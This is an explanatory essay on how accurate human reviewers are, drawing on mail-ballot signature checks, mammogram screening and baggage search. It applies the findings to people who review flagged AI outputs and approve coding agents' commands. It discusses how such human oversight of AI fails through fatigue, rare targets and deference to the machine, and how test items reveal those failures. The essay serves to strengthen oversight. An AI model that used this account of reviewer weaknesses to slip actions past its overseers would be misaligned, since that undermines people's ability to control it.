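Data from Washington State allow a check that doesn't require knowing how accurate the workers were. In *Vet Voice Foundation v. Hobbs*, the state supreme court opinion that upheld signature verification, González (2025) gives a mismatch rejection rate of 0.47 percent for the 2020 general election. If 0.225 percent of ballots had invalid signatures, fewer than half of the rejections could have been correct, even if workers caught every invalid signature. But the 0.225 percent figure rests on Street's guess about people signing the wrong envelope. If the true rate were 0.5 percent, every rejection could have been correct.

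The Washington figures are also evidence against a general trend towards leniency. State rules now require workers to presume that the signature is the voter's, yet rejections for mismatched signatures rose to 0.60 percent in the 2024 general election.

A check can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. Street gave the example of a pandemic, when it may be acceptable to tell many healthy people to stay at home to reach a few infected ones. Street also accepted that signature checks might deter some fraud. A 30 percent chance that the reviewer is right is a poor basis for sending the police to someone's house, but it is probably enough to pause a command that could wipe a database, since the user loses only a minute if the reviewer is wrong.

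### What the Washington audit can show

The Washington State Auditor's *Evaluating Washington's Ballot Rejection Rates* (2022) seems at first to refute Street. Auditors checked 7,257 signature decisions from the 2020 general election and estimated that counties had decided 98.7 percent of ballots appropriately.

The auditors first ran the signatures through comparison software. If the software classified a signature as genuine and the county had accepted it, they counted the decision as appropriate. At least two auditors with the same State Patrol training as county workers examined each remaining signature. In 542 cases, at least one auditor disagreed with the county. In 201 of those, the auditors' overall verdict differed from the county's, so they passed the cases to two experienced employees of the Secretary of State's office. These employees rejected the county's decision in 158 cases,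 or 2.2 percent of the sample. The 98.7 percent figure comes from extrapolating the results to the 3.6 million ballots from which the auditors drew the sample.

This level of agreement is easy to reach because rejections are so rare. A person who accepted every ballot without looking would have matched the counties' decisions about 99.5 percent of the time, slightly more often than the auditors did. The auditors disagreed with an estimated 1.3 percent of decisions, nearly three times the share of ballots that Washington rejected for a mismatch, so agreement could still have been 98.7 percent even if every one of those rejections was wrong.

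The auditor reports that the signatures on the vast majority of rejected ballots were obviously different from those on file, which is some evidence against that extreme case. It is also far more direct evidence about Street's first prediction than the overall percentage is.

High agreement can also hide large differences in strictness. Franklin County rejected 1.5 percent of its ballots for missing or mismatched signatures, and Columbia County rejected 0.04 percent. If workers from both counties judged the same ballots at those rates, they would agree on at least 98.4 percent of them. The auditor noticed that counties with low rejection rates were more willing to accept less conclusive signatures.

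Agreement between two reviewers doesn't establish accuracy, because both can make the same mistake. A signature that looks obviously different may still be the voter's own, because people's signatures change over the years. An auditor with the same training as the county worker, comparing the same two images, will probably be misled by the same change. Such errors are dependent, meaning that two people make them together more often than chance would produce. The audit was also unlikely to find false clears, since a forgery that fooled both the county and the software never reached an auditor. The auditor's finding of no racial bias in these decisions has similar limits.

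Agreement between two reviewers proves little about their accuracy. Two reviewers like the one in the running example would agree on about 81 percent of the queue if they made their mistakes independently. If they made exactly the same mistakes, they would agree on all of it, and each would still misjudge 105 of every 1,000 items.

Checking whether a verdict is right requires evidence other than a repeat of the same judgement. Herndon and colleagues built such evidence into a study that asked 1,797 Washington residents to judge 24 pairs of signatures. The same volunteer had written both signatures in each pair, so every rejection was a mistake. Election offices sometimes get such evidence when a voter confirms that a challenged ballot is genuine, but if the voter never replies, the office still doesn't know whether it was.

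A company that reviews AI outputs can use test items, and it can sometimes check verdicts on real cases against what happened or would have happened. For example, an engineer can run a blocked command in a disposable copy of the system to see what it would have deleted. Verdicts on conversations about violence are harder to check. If the police find a weapon and a written plan, the referral was probably right, but if they find nothing, the person may have been joking or changed their mind.

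### How to estimate the base rate

Confirmed cases are the easiest to count, but they give only a minimum. In the Washington case, the political scientist Michael Herron used convictions to identify 40 potential instances of voter fraud in recent years, none involving a signature on a mail-ballot envelope. The King County Canvassing Board called this method "obviously flawed and unreliable". Its objection was reasonable, because convictions depend on prosecutors as well as on fraud. González notes that King County's prosecutor declined to charge any of more than 100 people referred for suspected voter fraud, while Pierce County prosecuted several people, most of whom had voted on behalf of a relative who had recently died. Robert Stein, an expert for the state, added that known fraud may be rare because the checks deter it. Similarly, an AI company that has confirmed few harmful outputs can't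 tell from that count whether harm is rare, well deterred or badly detected.

A proxy such as Street's is an improvement only if it tracks the real quantity. Researchers at the University of Washington (2025) also found that about 0.2 percent of Washington ballots lacked a signature. This supports the number Street started from, but it doesn't show that people sign the wrong envelope equally often.

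The operator of a review pipeline is in a better position than Street was because it has the whole queue. It can draw a random sample of flagged outputs, including ones reviewers cleared, and investigate each far more thoroughly than a normal review would. If 20 out of 400 prove harmful, the base rate is probably between 3 and 8 percent. Rarer problems require larger samples. At a base rate of 0.5 percent, the operator would have to investigate about 4,000 outputs to find 20 harmful ones.

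Sampling blocks and clears separately makes better use of the investigators' time. The operator multiplies the harmful share of each group by that group's share of the queue, then adds the results. In the running example, 13.5 percent of the queue is blocked and 29.6 percent of that is harmful, while 86.5 percent is cleared and about 1.2 percent of that is harmful. Harmful items therefore make up 5 percent of the queue. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the clears, so they need the larger sample.

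The operator can estimate the base rate with less work by taking the share of items that reviewers block and correcting it for their error rates, using the formula in *Hard or Mislabeled?*. The running example gives (0.135 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10 − 0.20), which is again 5 percent. When harm is rare, however, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-block rate, because most blocks are mistakes. If the operator wrongly believed that rate to be 12 percent instead of 10, the estimate would fall to 2.2 percent, and if it believed the rate to be 8 percent, the estimate would rise to 7.6 percent.

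Any estimate of the base rate, whatever the method, holds only for the automated filter that produced the queue. Suppose 1,000 of a million outputs are harmful. A filter that flags 95 percent of the harmful outputs and 1.8 percent of the harmless ones produces a queue of about 18,900 items with a base rate of 5 percent. If the company then makes the filter more sensitive, and it flags 99 percent of the harmful outputs but also 20 percent of the harmless ones, the queue grows to about 200,800 items and the base rate falls to 0.5 percent.

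If the reviewers' error rates stay the same, they block 32 more harmful outputs than before, but they also make about 20,000 false blocks instead of 1,800. The share of blocks that are correct falls from about 30 percent to under 4 percent.

The error rates may well change too, partly because people may search less carefully when they seldom find anything. A precise filter also removes the easy harmless items and leaves the dark jokes and crime fiction that most resemble real threats, so a reviewer may block a larger share of the harmless items that remain. After any substantial change to the filter, the operator should therefore measure the base rate and the reviewers' errors again, separately for each type of flag. A queue with an average base rate of 5 percent could combine one type at 20 percent with another at 1 percent. A block would then be correct two times in three for the first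 type and about one time in thirteen for the second.

Sampling the queue also provides no information about harmful outputs that the filter missed. In the example, the original filter left about 981,000 outputs unflagged, and 50 of them were harmful. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged outputs would probably include none of the 50.

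## How fatigue, rare problems and trust in the machine change accuracy

The calculations so far kept a reviewer's error rates fixed while the base rate changed, but in practice the error rates may change too. A user who approves a coding agent's dangerous command late in the afternoon may be tired, may have stopped expecting danger after hundreds of safe commands, or may trust the agent. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. For example, a shorter working day would not help a user who trusts the agent too much.

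### Decline over a session

The idea that people miss more the longer they keep watch dates from the Second World War, when radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*). The psychologist Norman Mackworth then asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report each time it jumped two positions instead of one. They too got worse after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended 30-minute shifts. Psychologists call this decline a vigilance decrement. Because of it, rules give airport baggage screeners a break every 20 to 30 minutes.

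Most of the later evidence comes from laboratories, where a missed target harms nobody. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 studies in the medical database Medline but only four of real work, and the results of those four conflict. A wartime study of radar operators found the decline, but a later one that mixed simulated data into live air traffic did not. Baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks caught about as many simulated threats as screeners who worked for 20 minutes. The fourth study, from Norway's breast-screening programme, found a small decline.

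The largest test of a remedy took place in England, where two readers look at every woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. A missed cancer is like a false clear, and an unnecessary recall is like a false block. Both readers work through batches of about 35 women, normally in the same order, so if attention flags towards the end of a batch, both are most likely to make mistakes on the same women.

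Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tried to fix this in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*. Software randomly assigned the two readers to work through each batch in the same order or in opposite orders. The trial ran for a year in each of 46 screening centres, with 360 readers and almost 1.2 million women.

Having the two readers work in opposite orders made no detectable difference to cancer detection. Pairs found cancer in 0.88 percent of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87 percent when they worked in the same order. If fresh readers had been catching cancers that tired readers missed, the opposite-order pairs should have disagreed more often, but they disagreed in 3.43 percent of cases, compared with 3.48 percent for same-order pairs. The trial was large enough to make this null result informative. The researchers had hoped for one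 extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points, and the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was 0.04 points.

Cancer detection seems to have declined little over a batch, so reversing the order would have had little to correct. Individual readers were about as likely to detect a cancer at the 40th case as at the first. However, they became less willing to recall women, with the recall rate falling from 6.4 percent at the start of a batch to 4.6 percent at the 40th case.

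A batch takes 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to show. The 2024 analysis therefore combined batches that a reader had examined back to back into sessions of up to 200 women. For most readers, that meant more than two hours of work.

| Cases since a break of at least 20 minutes | Women recalled | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
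| 100th case | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th case | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

The readers got faster and raised fewer false alarms, and cancer detection did not change significantly, though it could still have fallen modestly. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2 percent with every five further cases, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.6 percent to a very slight rise. Compounded over 200 cases, the estimate is a fall of about 8 percent, and the largest fall within the interval is about 21 percent. In the Norwegian study, detected cancers fell by 5 percent over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19 percent.

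Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think readers become more reluctant to recall women as a session goes on, without getting worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. If readers start by recalling women on very faint signs, becoming slightly more reluctant mostly prevents false alarms. Norwegian readers may have started from a stricter standard, in which case the same shift would make them miss some cancers.

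A reviewer of flagged conversations is like a mammogram reader in that the item stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. In Mackworth's test, each signal was a single jump of a clock hand, which an observer could miss by blinking. Someone who watches a coding agent's actions scroll past in real time is closer to a radar operator, so the older research is probably the better guide for that work. The English mammogram readers were also qualified specialists who examine at least 5,000 cases a year and choose when to rest, so a new contractor with a quota may tire sooner than they do.

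### Speed in signature checking

At five seconds per signature, a worker checks 720 signatures an hour. The Los Angeles Times contrasts that pace with verification by professionals in legal proceedings, which can take hours, and quotes an elections director in Pennsylvania who said of the staff, "There's no training." These are good reasons to worry about accuracy. But the article does not measure how accuracy changes with speed or over a shift, so any effect of fatigue is an assumption. The FBI and Noblis handwriting study cannot be used to measure these effects either, because its examiners spread their comparisons over about ten months.

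Evidence from other jobs suggests that an imposed pace affects accuracy more than the length of a session. In a study of 22 airport baggage screeners described by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, accuracy held up fairly well over time when bags arrived at a low or medium rate, but declined at a high rate. An election office with thousands of envelopes and a counting deadline could easily impose a similarly fast pace.

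Ordering people to slow down may not help much. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reviews earlier experiments in which longer compulsory search times did not reduce misses in a difficult search. Mammogram readers also sped up by a quarter during long sessions without a significant loss of accuracy, although they still spent almost a minute on each case. An election office could test this on its own staff by giving them signature pairs of known origin, with either five or thirty seconds per pair, early and late in a shift.

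### Missing what is rare

People also miss more targets when targets seldom appear, even if they are rested and have no time limit. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search simulated baggage images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

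*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) looked for the same effect in a hospital. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammogram cases, half of them with cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. They added the cases slowly enough that cancer remained rare, at about 1 percent of cases. Six of the radiologists later judged all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer.

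The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers they missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. The false alarm rate was 20 percent in the clinic and 27 percent in the laboratory, but that difference could be due to chance.

The two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that an unnecessary recall would not frighten a real patient, so they had less reason to hold back from recalling patients. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic. This addresses the concern that radiologists made less effort there better than the concern that they were more wary of false alarms. The sample was also small, with 15 misses in 50 cancers, so the true miss rate in the clinic could plausibly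 be anywhere from 19 to 44 percent.

Signal detection theory, the standard model for decisions of this kind, helps to show what changed. It separates a person's ability to distinguish targets from other items, written *d*′, from the criterion, *c*, which is the amount of evidence the person wants before reporting a target:

*d*′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

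The hit rate is the share of targets that the person reports, and z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A higher *c* means the person is more reluctant to report a target.

The radiologists' criterion, *c*, rises from about −0.3 in the laboratory to 0.2 in the clinic, but their discrimination, *d*′, also falls, from 1.8 to 1.4. If only the criterion had changed, by enough to cut false alarms from 27 to 20 percent, misses would have risen from 12 to only about 17 percent. The rest of the increase in misses must come from poorer discrimination, some other difference between a clinic and a laboratory, or chance.

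In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to distinguish targets did not change reliably. The shift was no smaller among professionals than among novices. The average is probably too high, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. The researchers also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. Still, they expect almost any future study to find a shift in the same direction.

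Even when harmful items are common enough in the queue as a whole, reviewers can still miss the rarest kinds. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. The rare items may also have been harder to recognise, which could explain some of the gap.

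Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies where people learned after every item whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In some tasks without feedback, the effect reverses. People sorting items into categories tend to widen a category as its members become rarer, so they include milder cases that they would once have left out.

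This makes it hard to predict which way reviewers will drift in AI review. Looking for one harmful command in a long log is a search, and rarity will probably lead to false clears. Deciding whether a remark about violence is a serious threat is closer to sorting, and a reviewer who sees few real threats and never learns how cases ended might gradually start to block dark jokes. Appeals should have the opposite effect, making reviewers more willing to clear, because they reveal only false blocks.

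Rarity may increase misses less in signature checking than in radiology. Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same unfamiliar face, a task similar to comparing signatures. Rarity increased misses only when participants received feedback, and election workers hardly ever learn that a signature they accepted was forged.

### Deference to the machine

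When a reviewer receives an output that a machine has flagged, they already know the machine classed it as suspicious. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) used a randomised experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece to test how this kind of prior assessment affects experts.

Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were correct, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. For some teachers the work deserved 8, so the proposed grade was too harsh, and for others it deserved 2, so the grade was too generous. The researchers also randomly labeled the grade as coming from a colleague or an AI system. The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

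When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers ended up 1.39 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had proposed it and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. The difference is 0.20 points, or about 14 percent of the error under the colleague label. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, it rises to 0.30 points, or 22 percent. When the proposed grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference, though that estimate was imprecise.

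When the proposed grade was labelled as a colleague's, teachers still finished 1.39 points from the correct grade on average, even though a list of correct answers made it easy to work out. That is almost half the proposed grade's three-point error. Since every teacher saw a proposed grade, the experiment cannot separate the effect of anchoring on the 5 from error that would have occurred anyway. But it does suggest that any earlier verdict can pull a reviewer towards it, whether it came from a person or an AI.

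It is less clear why the AI label added to the error. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect of the harsh grade to the AI's perceived competence. However, they asked about competence only after the teachers had graded, and the teachers rated the human grader as more able in both versions. The effect was clearest among younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers, so the study doesn't suggest that people who know technology well are the most sceptical reviewers. These subgroup results are suggestive at best, because some of the confidence intervals overlap.

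A harsh grade is roughly like a flag on a harmless conversation. If the comparison holds, deference would produce false blocks, and a second reviewer who saw the same flag could make the same mistake. With a coding agent, deference produces false approvals instead, because the machine proposes the action and a trusting user lets it through.

Radiology provides evidence both for and against deference to AI. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists judged 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. But Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and on average performed no better with them. The two results are compatible, because a person can give good advice too little weight and still follow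 bad advice often enough to do harm.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that radiologists treated the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent, although the two overlapped. Reviewers of flagged outputs could easily make a related mistake. If 5 percent of flagged outputs are harmful, that rate already reflects the flag, because every item in the queue has one. A reviewer who starts from 5 percent and then leans towards blocking because the classifier flagged the output has counted the flag twice.

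### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Claude Code users approved 97 percent of the agent's permission requests under the old system of manual prompts. We can't tell from this rate alone whether they had stopped paying attention, because it could be the same whether they caught every dangerous request or none. For example, if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who approves 970 of the 1,000 refuses 30, and the dangerous one may or may not be among those 30.

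There are still good reasons to distrust approvals given at that rate. Danger is rare, which favours a stricter criterion for objecting. The user also gets immediate feedback, because the command runs and usually nothing bad happens. In the search experiments, the largest shifts went with this kind of feedback. A user's confidence isn't much reassurance either, given how the programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fared with silent defects.

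Auto mode changes all of these conditions. Dangerous requests should be less rare among those that still reach users, which should make users more alert. But each request now comes with a machine's verdict. Some users may accept every block without thinking, and others may start overriding blocks by habit after seeing a few that were plainly mistaken. Mixing harmless test items into the requests would show which habit is more common.

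### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The evidence for compulsory short sessions is weaker than their popularity suggests. Breaks reduced the vigilance decrement in most laboratory studies that tried them, and they are still a sensible precaution for anyone monitoring an agent live. But when mammogram readers took a break, their recall rate rose part of the way back to its higher starting level. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the recall rates at the start and end of a long session amounts to 28,400 unnecessary recalls. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend letting experts work without interruption for as long as they choose, up to several sessions of 200 cases. A company that reviews AI outputs could start with the same rule and check whether its reviewers miss more test items late in a shift.

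Rotation between tasks is harder to judge, because neither of the English breast-screening studies tested it. It may give the same partial reset as a break. Some experimental evidence suggests that moving reviewers for a while to a queue where harm is common might also counteract the effect of rarity.

Wolfe's group tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including slower responses and a second searcher. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only adding short bursts of images with frequent targets worked. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained a target, among 1,000 baggage images, 2 percent of which did, and gave feedback only during the bursts. Chen and Howe report that people then missed targets no more often in the ordinary stretches than in the bursts, but also raised more false alarms, so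 *d*′ stayed about the same. Later studies of cervical-cancer and baggage screeners did find some improvement in *d*′. The benefit fades within a few dozen items, so the bursts have to be repeated.

Chen and Howe tested whether a constant supply of known targets could replace a second reader. In one arrangement, two volunteers searched every image and a third person settled disagreements. In the other, one volunteer searched each image, along with many extra images that all contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent. Reviewers then checked what the volunteer had reported. With imitation tumours, the extra targets increased both hits and false alarms, and *d*′ was about the same as with two readers. The experiment was small, but the result was discouraging enough that they advised against a clinical trial. In a companion experiment with letters,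 people took 22.8 seconds to declare an image empty with the extra targets and 13.5 seconds without them, so the arrangement saved less work than the number of images suggests.

Known positives therefore mainly make reviewers more willing to block. Whether this helps depends on the share of items that are harmful and on what a block does. If 100 of 10,000 items are harmful, a reviewer who moved from the error rates that Evans and colleagues measured in the clinic to those they measured in the laboratory would catch 18 more harmful items. The reviewer would also wrongly block 693 more harmless ones, or about 39 for each extra catch.

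The known positives also have to resemble the harm that reviewers are missing. Chen and Howe note that Wolfe's group found that frequent decoys helped people find a rare tool when the decoys were other tools. A common water bottle did not help people find a rare gun. By the same logic, planted commands that leak passwords would probably not make a reviewer better at noticing threats of violence. Planting many test items also changes the behaviour they are meant to measure. A reviewer who misses 12 percent of harmful items when half the items are harmful may miss far more in the normal queue, where harm is rarer.

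Telling reviewers after every item that they were right to clear it could make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram-search experiment in which exaggerating participants' misses reversed the shift, but doing this to staff means lying to them, and they may find out. Periodically giving reviewers an honest report of the harmful test items they cleared seems a reasonable compromise. There is little direct evidence on such reports, since all the meta-analysis's estimates of their effect came from a single publication.

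The obvious remedy for deference is to have reviewers record a verdict before they see the machine's. The teachers' experiment suggests this could help but did not test it, because no group graded the work first. Reviewers of flagged outputs also can't be wholly unaware of the machine's opinion, since they know it flagged them. A company can still hide the type of flag, the classifier's score and any recommended action until the reviewer has decided, then compare the first and final verdicts on test items. Reviewers should see the score only if it corrects more mistakes than it introduces. Mixing in unflagged outputs would hide more of the machine's opinion, but it would also make harm rarer in the queue, which could lead reviewers to miss more of it.

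An easier measure is to warn reviewers that the AI makes errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 93 percent of people who had been told about the AI's errors later reported noticing some, compared with 82 percent of those who had not. However, the two groups' estimates of the AI's error rate did not differ significantly, and noticing that a system makes mistakes is easier than catching a particular one. The EDPS suggests training reviewers and showing them how confident the AI is, but a confidence score can also mislead them when it is wrong.

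Giving reviewers more context may help more than improving how the machine's view is displayed. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, but information that the AI lacked did. Such context could be the rest of the conversation for a flagged message, or a list of the files that a command would delete.

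## How to find and reduce demographic bias in review

Fatigue, rarity and deference can affect a reviewer's decisions about everyone in the queue. A reviewer can also make more mistakes about some groups than about others, and an average error rate hides this. Suppose a tenth of users write in a particular dialect. A reviewer who wrongly blocks 10 percent of harmless conversations overall might block 19 percent of those users' harmless conversations and 9 percent of everyone else's.

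The most detailed evidence again comes from mail ballots. Rejection rates clearly differ between demographic groups, but it is much harder to establish how much of the difference comes from the people who check the signatures.

### Washington's rejected ballots

Herndon and colleagues sorted about 13.7 million Washington ballots by the voter's surname. The ballots came from the six general elections between 2019 and 2024.

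| Reason for rejection | White surnames | Hispanic surnames | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature mismatch | 0.46% | 1.03% | 2.2 |
| Late ballot | 0.30% | 0.37% | 1.2 |

In nine central counties with large Hispanic populations, the signature mismatch rate was 0.31 percent for White voters and 0.98 percent for Hispanic voters. Each county rejected Hispanic voters' signatures at least twice as often as White voters'.

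The researchers included late ballots because identifying a late postmark requires no judgement. If Hispanic voters had more trouble voting by mail, they would also send in many more late ballots. The gap is much larger for mismatches than for late ballots, so Herndon and colleagues conclude that election officials' discretion is the main cause.

But age could produce the same pattern without any bias. Allard, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Trends in Rejected Mailed Ballots in Washington State*, report that in general elections from 2020 to 2024, counties rejected 2.56 percent of ballots from voters aged 18 to 25 for a mismatch, compared with 0.09 percent from voters aged 66 and over, a 28-fold difference. For late ballots, the rates were 0.53 and 0.16 percent, about a threefold difference. A group with many young voters will therefore tend to have a large gap in rejections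 for mismatches and a small one in rejections for lateness, even if counties treat everyone of the same age alike.

To illustrate the size of this effect, suppose the four age bands that Allard and colleagues use (18–25, 26–45, 46–65 and 66 and over) make up 20, 40, 30 and 10 percent of one group's voters, and 10, 30, 30 and 30 percent of another's. At the statewide rates for each age band, the younger group would have 1.5 times as many mismatches and 1.2 times as many late ballots per voter as the older group. Age alone would then account for the whole gap in late ballots and part of the gap in mismatches.

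In the abstract of a later dissertation, *The American Dilemma in Election Administration*, Herndon (2026) writes that age largely drives the racial gaps in ballot rejection. In the supporting chapter, which uses California's 2022 general election, Herndon claims only that age explains part of the gaps. Riverside County rejected about 0.9 percent of Latino voters' ballots for a mismatch and 0.4 percent of White voters'. Among voters under 25, however, the rates were 3.0 percent for Hispanic voters and 3.3 percent for White voters. Herndon did not account for voting experience, so some of the apparent effect of age may come from inexperience.

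Age can explain the gap without making the rejections correct. A 20-year-old whose genuine signature is rejected because it has changed since their driving test loses a vote even if the reviewer isn't prejudiced. If most of the rejected signatures are genuine, the check makes far more errors on young people's signatures, which is also a demographic disparity.

Another weakness of the comparison with late ballots is that voters can fix, or "cure", a challenged signature but not a late ballot, and Herndon and colleagues had only each ballot's final status. Allard and colleagues tracked both challenges and cures. Across primary and general elections, counties challenged 2.2 percent of Hispanic voters' ballots over a missing or mismatched signature, compared with 1.5 percent of White voters' ballots. Hispanic voters cured 50.7 percent of their challenged ballots, compared with 60.1 percent for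 White voters. Multiplying each group's challenge rate by the share of challenged ballots left uncured gives final rejection rates of about 1.1 and 0.6 percent. Some of the final gap arises after the first reviewer's decision, because the ratio between the groups' rejection rates would have been about 1.5 instead of 1.8 if their cure rates had been equal.

Unsigned ballots make a better comparison than late ones. It takes no skill to see that an envelope has no signature, and the voter gets a similar chance to fix it. The Washington State Auditor estimated racial disparities for both kinds of rejection in the 2020 general election, after accounting for county, age, sex, voting history and several other factors. The odds of rejection relative to White voters were:

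| Voters | Signature mismatch | Unsigned ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1.31 | 0.84 |
| Black | 2.08 | 1.25 |

For Hispanic voters, the two figures are too close to tell apart statistically, so this comparison gives little evidence that judging signatures adds to the disparity. It does seem to add to the disparity for Black and Asian voters, which could be due to bias or to more variation in their signatures. The auditor cites the American Civil Liberties Union's point that people who sign in a new language may do so less consistently.

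These estimates could also understate bias. The model adjusts for whether a county rejected the voter's ballot in that year's primary, and if bias caused some of those rejections, the adjustment removes part of that bias from the estimates. The auditor also had to predict each voter's race from name and address, because Washington does not record it.

The auditor also looked for bias more directly, by searching the 542 disputed signatures from the audit for racial or ethnic patterns. It found none and reported "no evidence of bias". This is mildly reassuring, but the test could easily have missed a real bias. If the audit team tended to distrust the same signatures as county workers, it would have agreed with their biased decisions. Rejections are also rare. Even if bias caused the entire statewide gap that Herndon and colleagues found, it would account for only about six rejections in every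 1,000 ballots from Hispanic voters.

The auditor also suggested that cultural factors outside officials' control affect rejection rates, but the signature review did not test that explanation. A more decisive study would compare voters of the same age in the same county when ballots are first challenged, before voters can cure them. *Vote-by-Mail Ballot Rejections in Washington State* (Allard, Grumbach and colleagues, 2026) still lists differences by age, race and ethnicity among the questions that need research.

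### What the signature experiment can establish

An experiment can avoid many of these problems by controlling who signs what. In one such experiment, Herndon and colleagues showed 24 genuine signature pairs to 1,797 Washington residents, who imagined that they were election workers. Each pair combined a pen signature with one from a digital pad, and a printed name appeared above it. Nine of the names sounded Hispanic, such as Esperanza Davila, and fifteen sounded White, such as Penny Cox.

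Participants accepted 55.0 percent of the signature pairs with Hispanic names and 60.5 percent of those with White names. Weighting the sample to resemble Washington's electorate reduced the gap from 5.5 to 4.1 percentage points. Both rates are far below those in real elections. The researchers note that participants were not told to presume a signature valid and had no canvassing board to correct them.

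Herndon and colleagues assigned the names to volunteers at random, regardless of ethnicity, and attribute the whole gap to the names. The design does not justify that much confidence. A different volunteer signed each name, so the Hispanic and White names also differed in handwriting. Random assignment would even out the handwriting over many repetitions of the experiment, but the researchers assigned the names only once, to 24 people. Suppose one of the nine volunteers with a Hispanic name signed so inconsistently that participants accepted that pair 10 percent of the time instead of 60 percent. That alone would lower the average for Hispanic names by 5.6 points, the entire gap.

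The published confidence interval, 4.6 to 6.3 points before weighting, leaves this uncertainty out. It allows for the chance selection of participants but treats the 24 pairs as if they were the only signatures of interest. If *s* is the standard deviation of the acceptance rate from one pair to another, the standard error that comes from the choice of signatures is:

*s* × √(1/9 + 1/15) ≈ 0.42*s*

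If *s* is 15 points, the standard error is 6.3 points, which is larger than the 5.5-point gap. The gap would be statistically significant only if *s* were below roughly 6 points, and signatures probably differ in difficulty by more than that.

The names also differ in length. The Hispanic names average about 14 letters and the White names fewer than 12, and a longer name gives the signer more chances to vary. Assigning volunteers at random cannot remove this difference. Its effect in real elections is probably small, since the Washington State Auditor found that each extra character raised the odds of a mismatch by only about 1.7 percent. But the effect may be larger among the volunteers, who were signing names that were not their own, without years of practice.

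Participants who felt warmer towards White people than towards immigrants accepted fewer of the signatures with Hispanic names, but this difference in warmth did not predict how many signatures with White names they accepted. This result is harder to explain by handwriting, because poor handwriting should have put off all participants to a similar degree. The analysis is correlational, and the researchers call it exploratory, but it makes some effect of the names more likely than the main comparison does alone.

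A better design is to show different people the same signatures under different names. Herndon did this with 787 White undergraduates and four pairs of genuine but illegible signatures. Herndon assigned the names at random, so one student might see a pair under the name Jamal Spencer while another saw the same pair under James Sullivan. Students who rated White people more warmly than other groups were more likely to accept signatures with White names and reject those with Black or Latino names.

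This removes the handwriting problem, but four pairs is still a small number. The instructions also told students that the signatures came from a ballot initiative to expand health care for immigrants, which may have brought their views on immigration to mind. Since students are not election workers, the experiment is better evidence that names can influence this kind of judgement than that names caused the gap in Washington.

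### When reviewers disagree about harm

Whether a signature is genuine doesn't depend on who reviews it, so a difference in how often genuine signatures are rejected is a difference in error rates. Whether an AI output is harmful often has no such fixed answer, and judgements can depend on who makes them. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked more than 600 people of different ages, genders and ethnicities to rate AI-generated images from about 1,000 prompts. Groups differed in how harmful they found the images, and the differences depended on the context, so a company can't correct for them by treating one group as generally stricter. The pattern may be different for conversations or computer commands.

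Some of these differences are mistakes and some are not. Suppose two reviewers disagree about a message in which a teenager promises to "cook" a classmate. If one of them doesn't know that this can be slang for beating someone in a game, that is a factual error, which a colleague who knows the slang can correct. If both understand the message and the policy bans only credible threats, a reviewer who blocks it for being unkind has misapplied the policy. But if they agree on the meaning and the policy, they may still differ over how likely violence must be before a threat counts as credible. Neither is mistaken, so the company has to choose a threshold, write it down and accept that some reasonable people would have chosen another.

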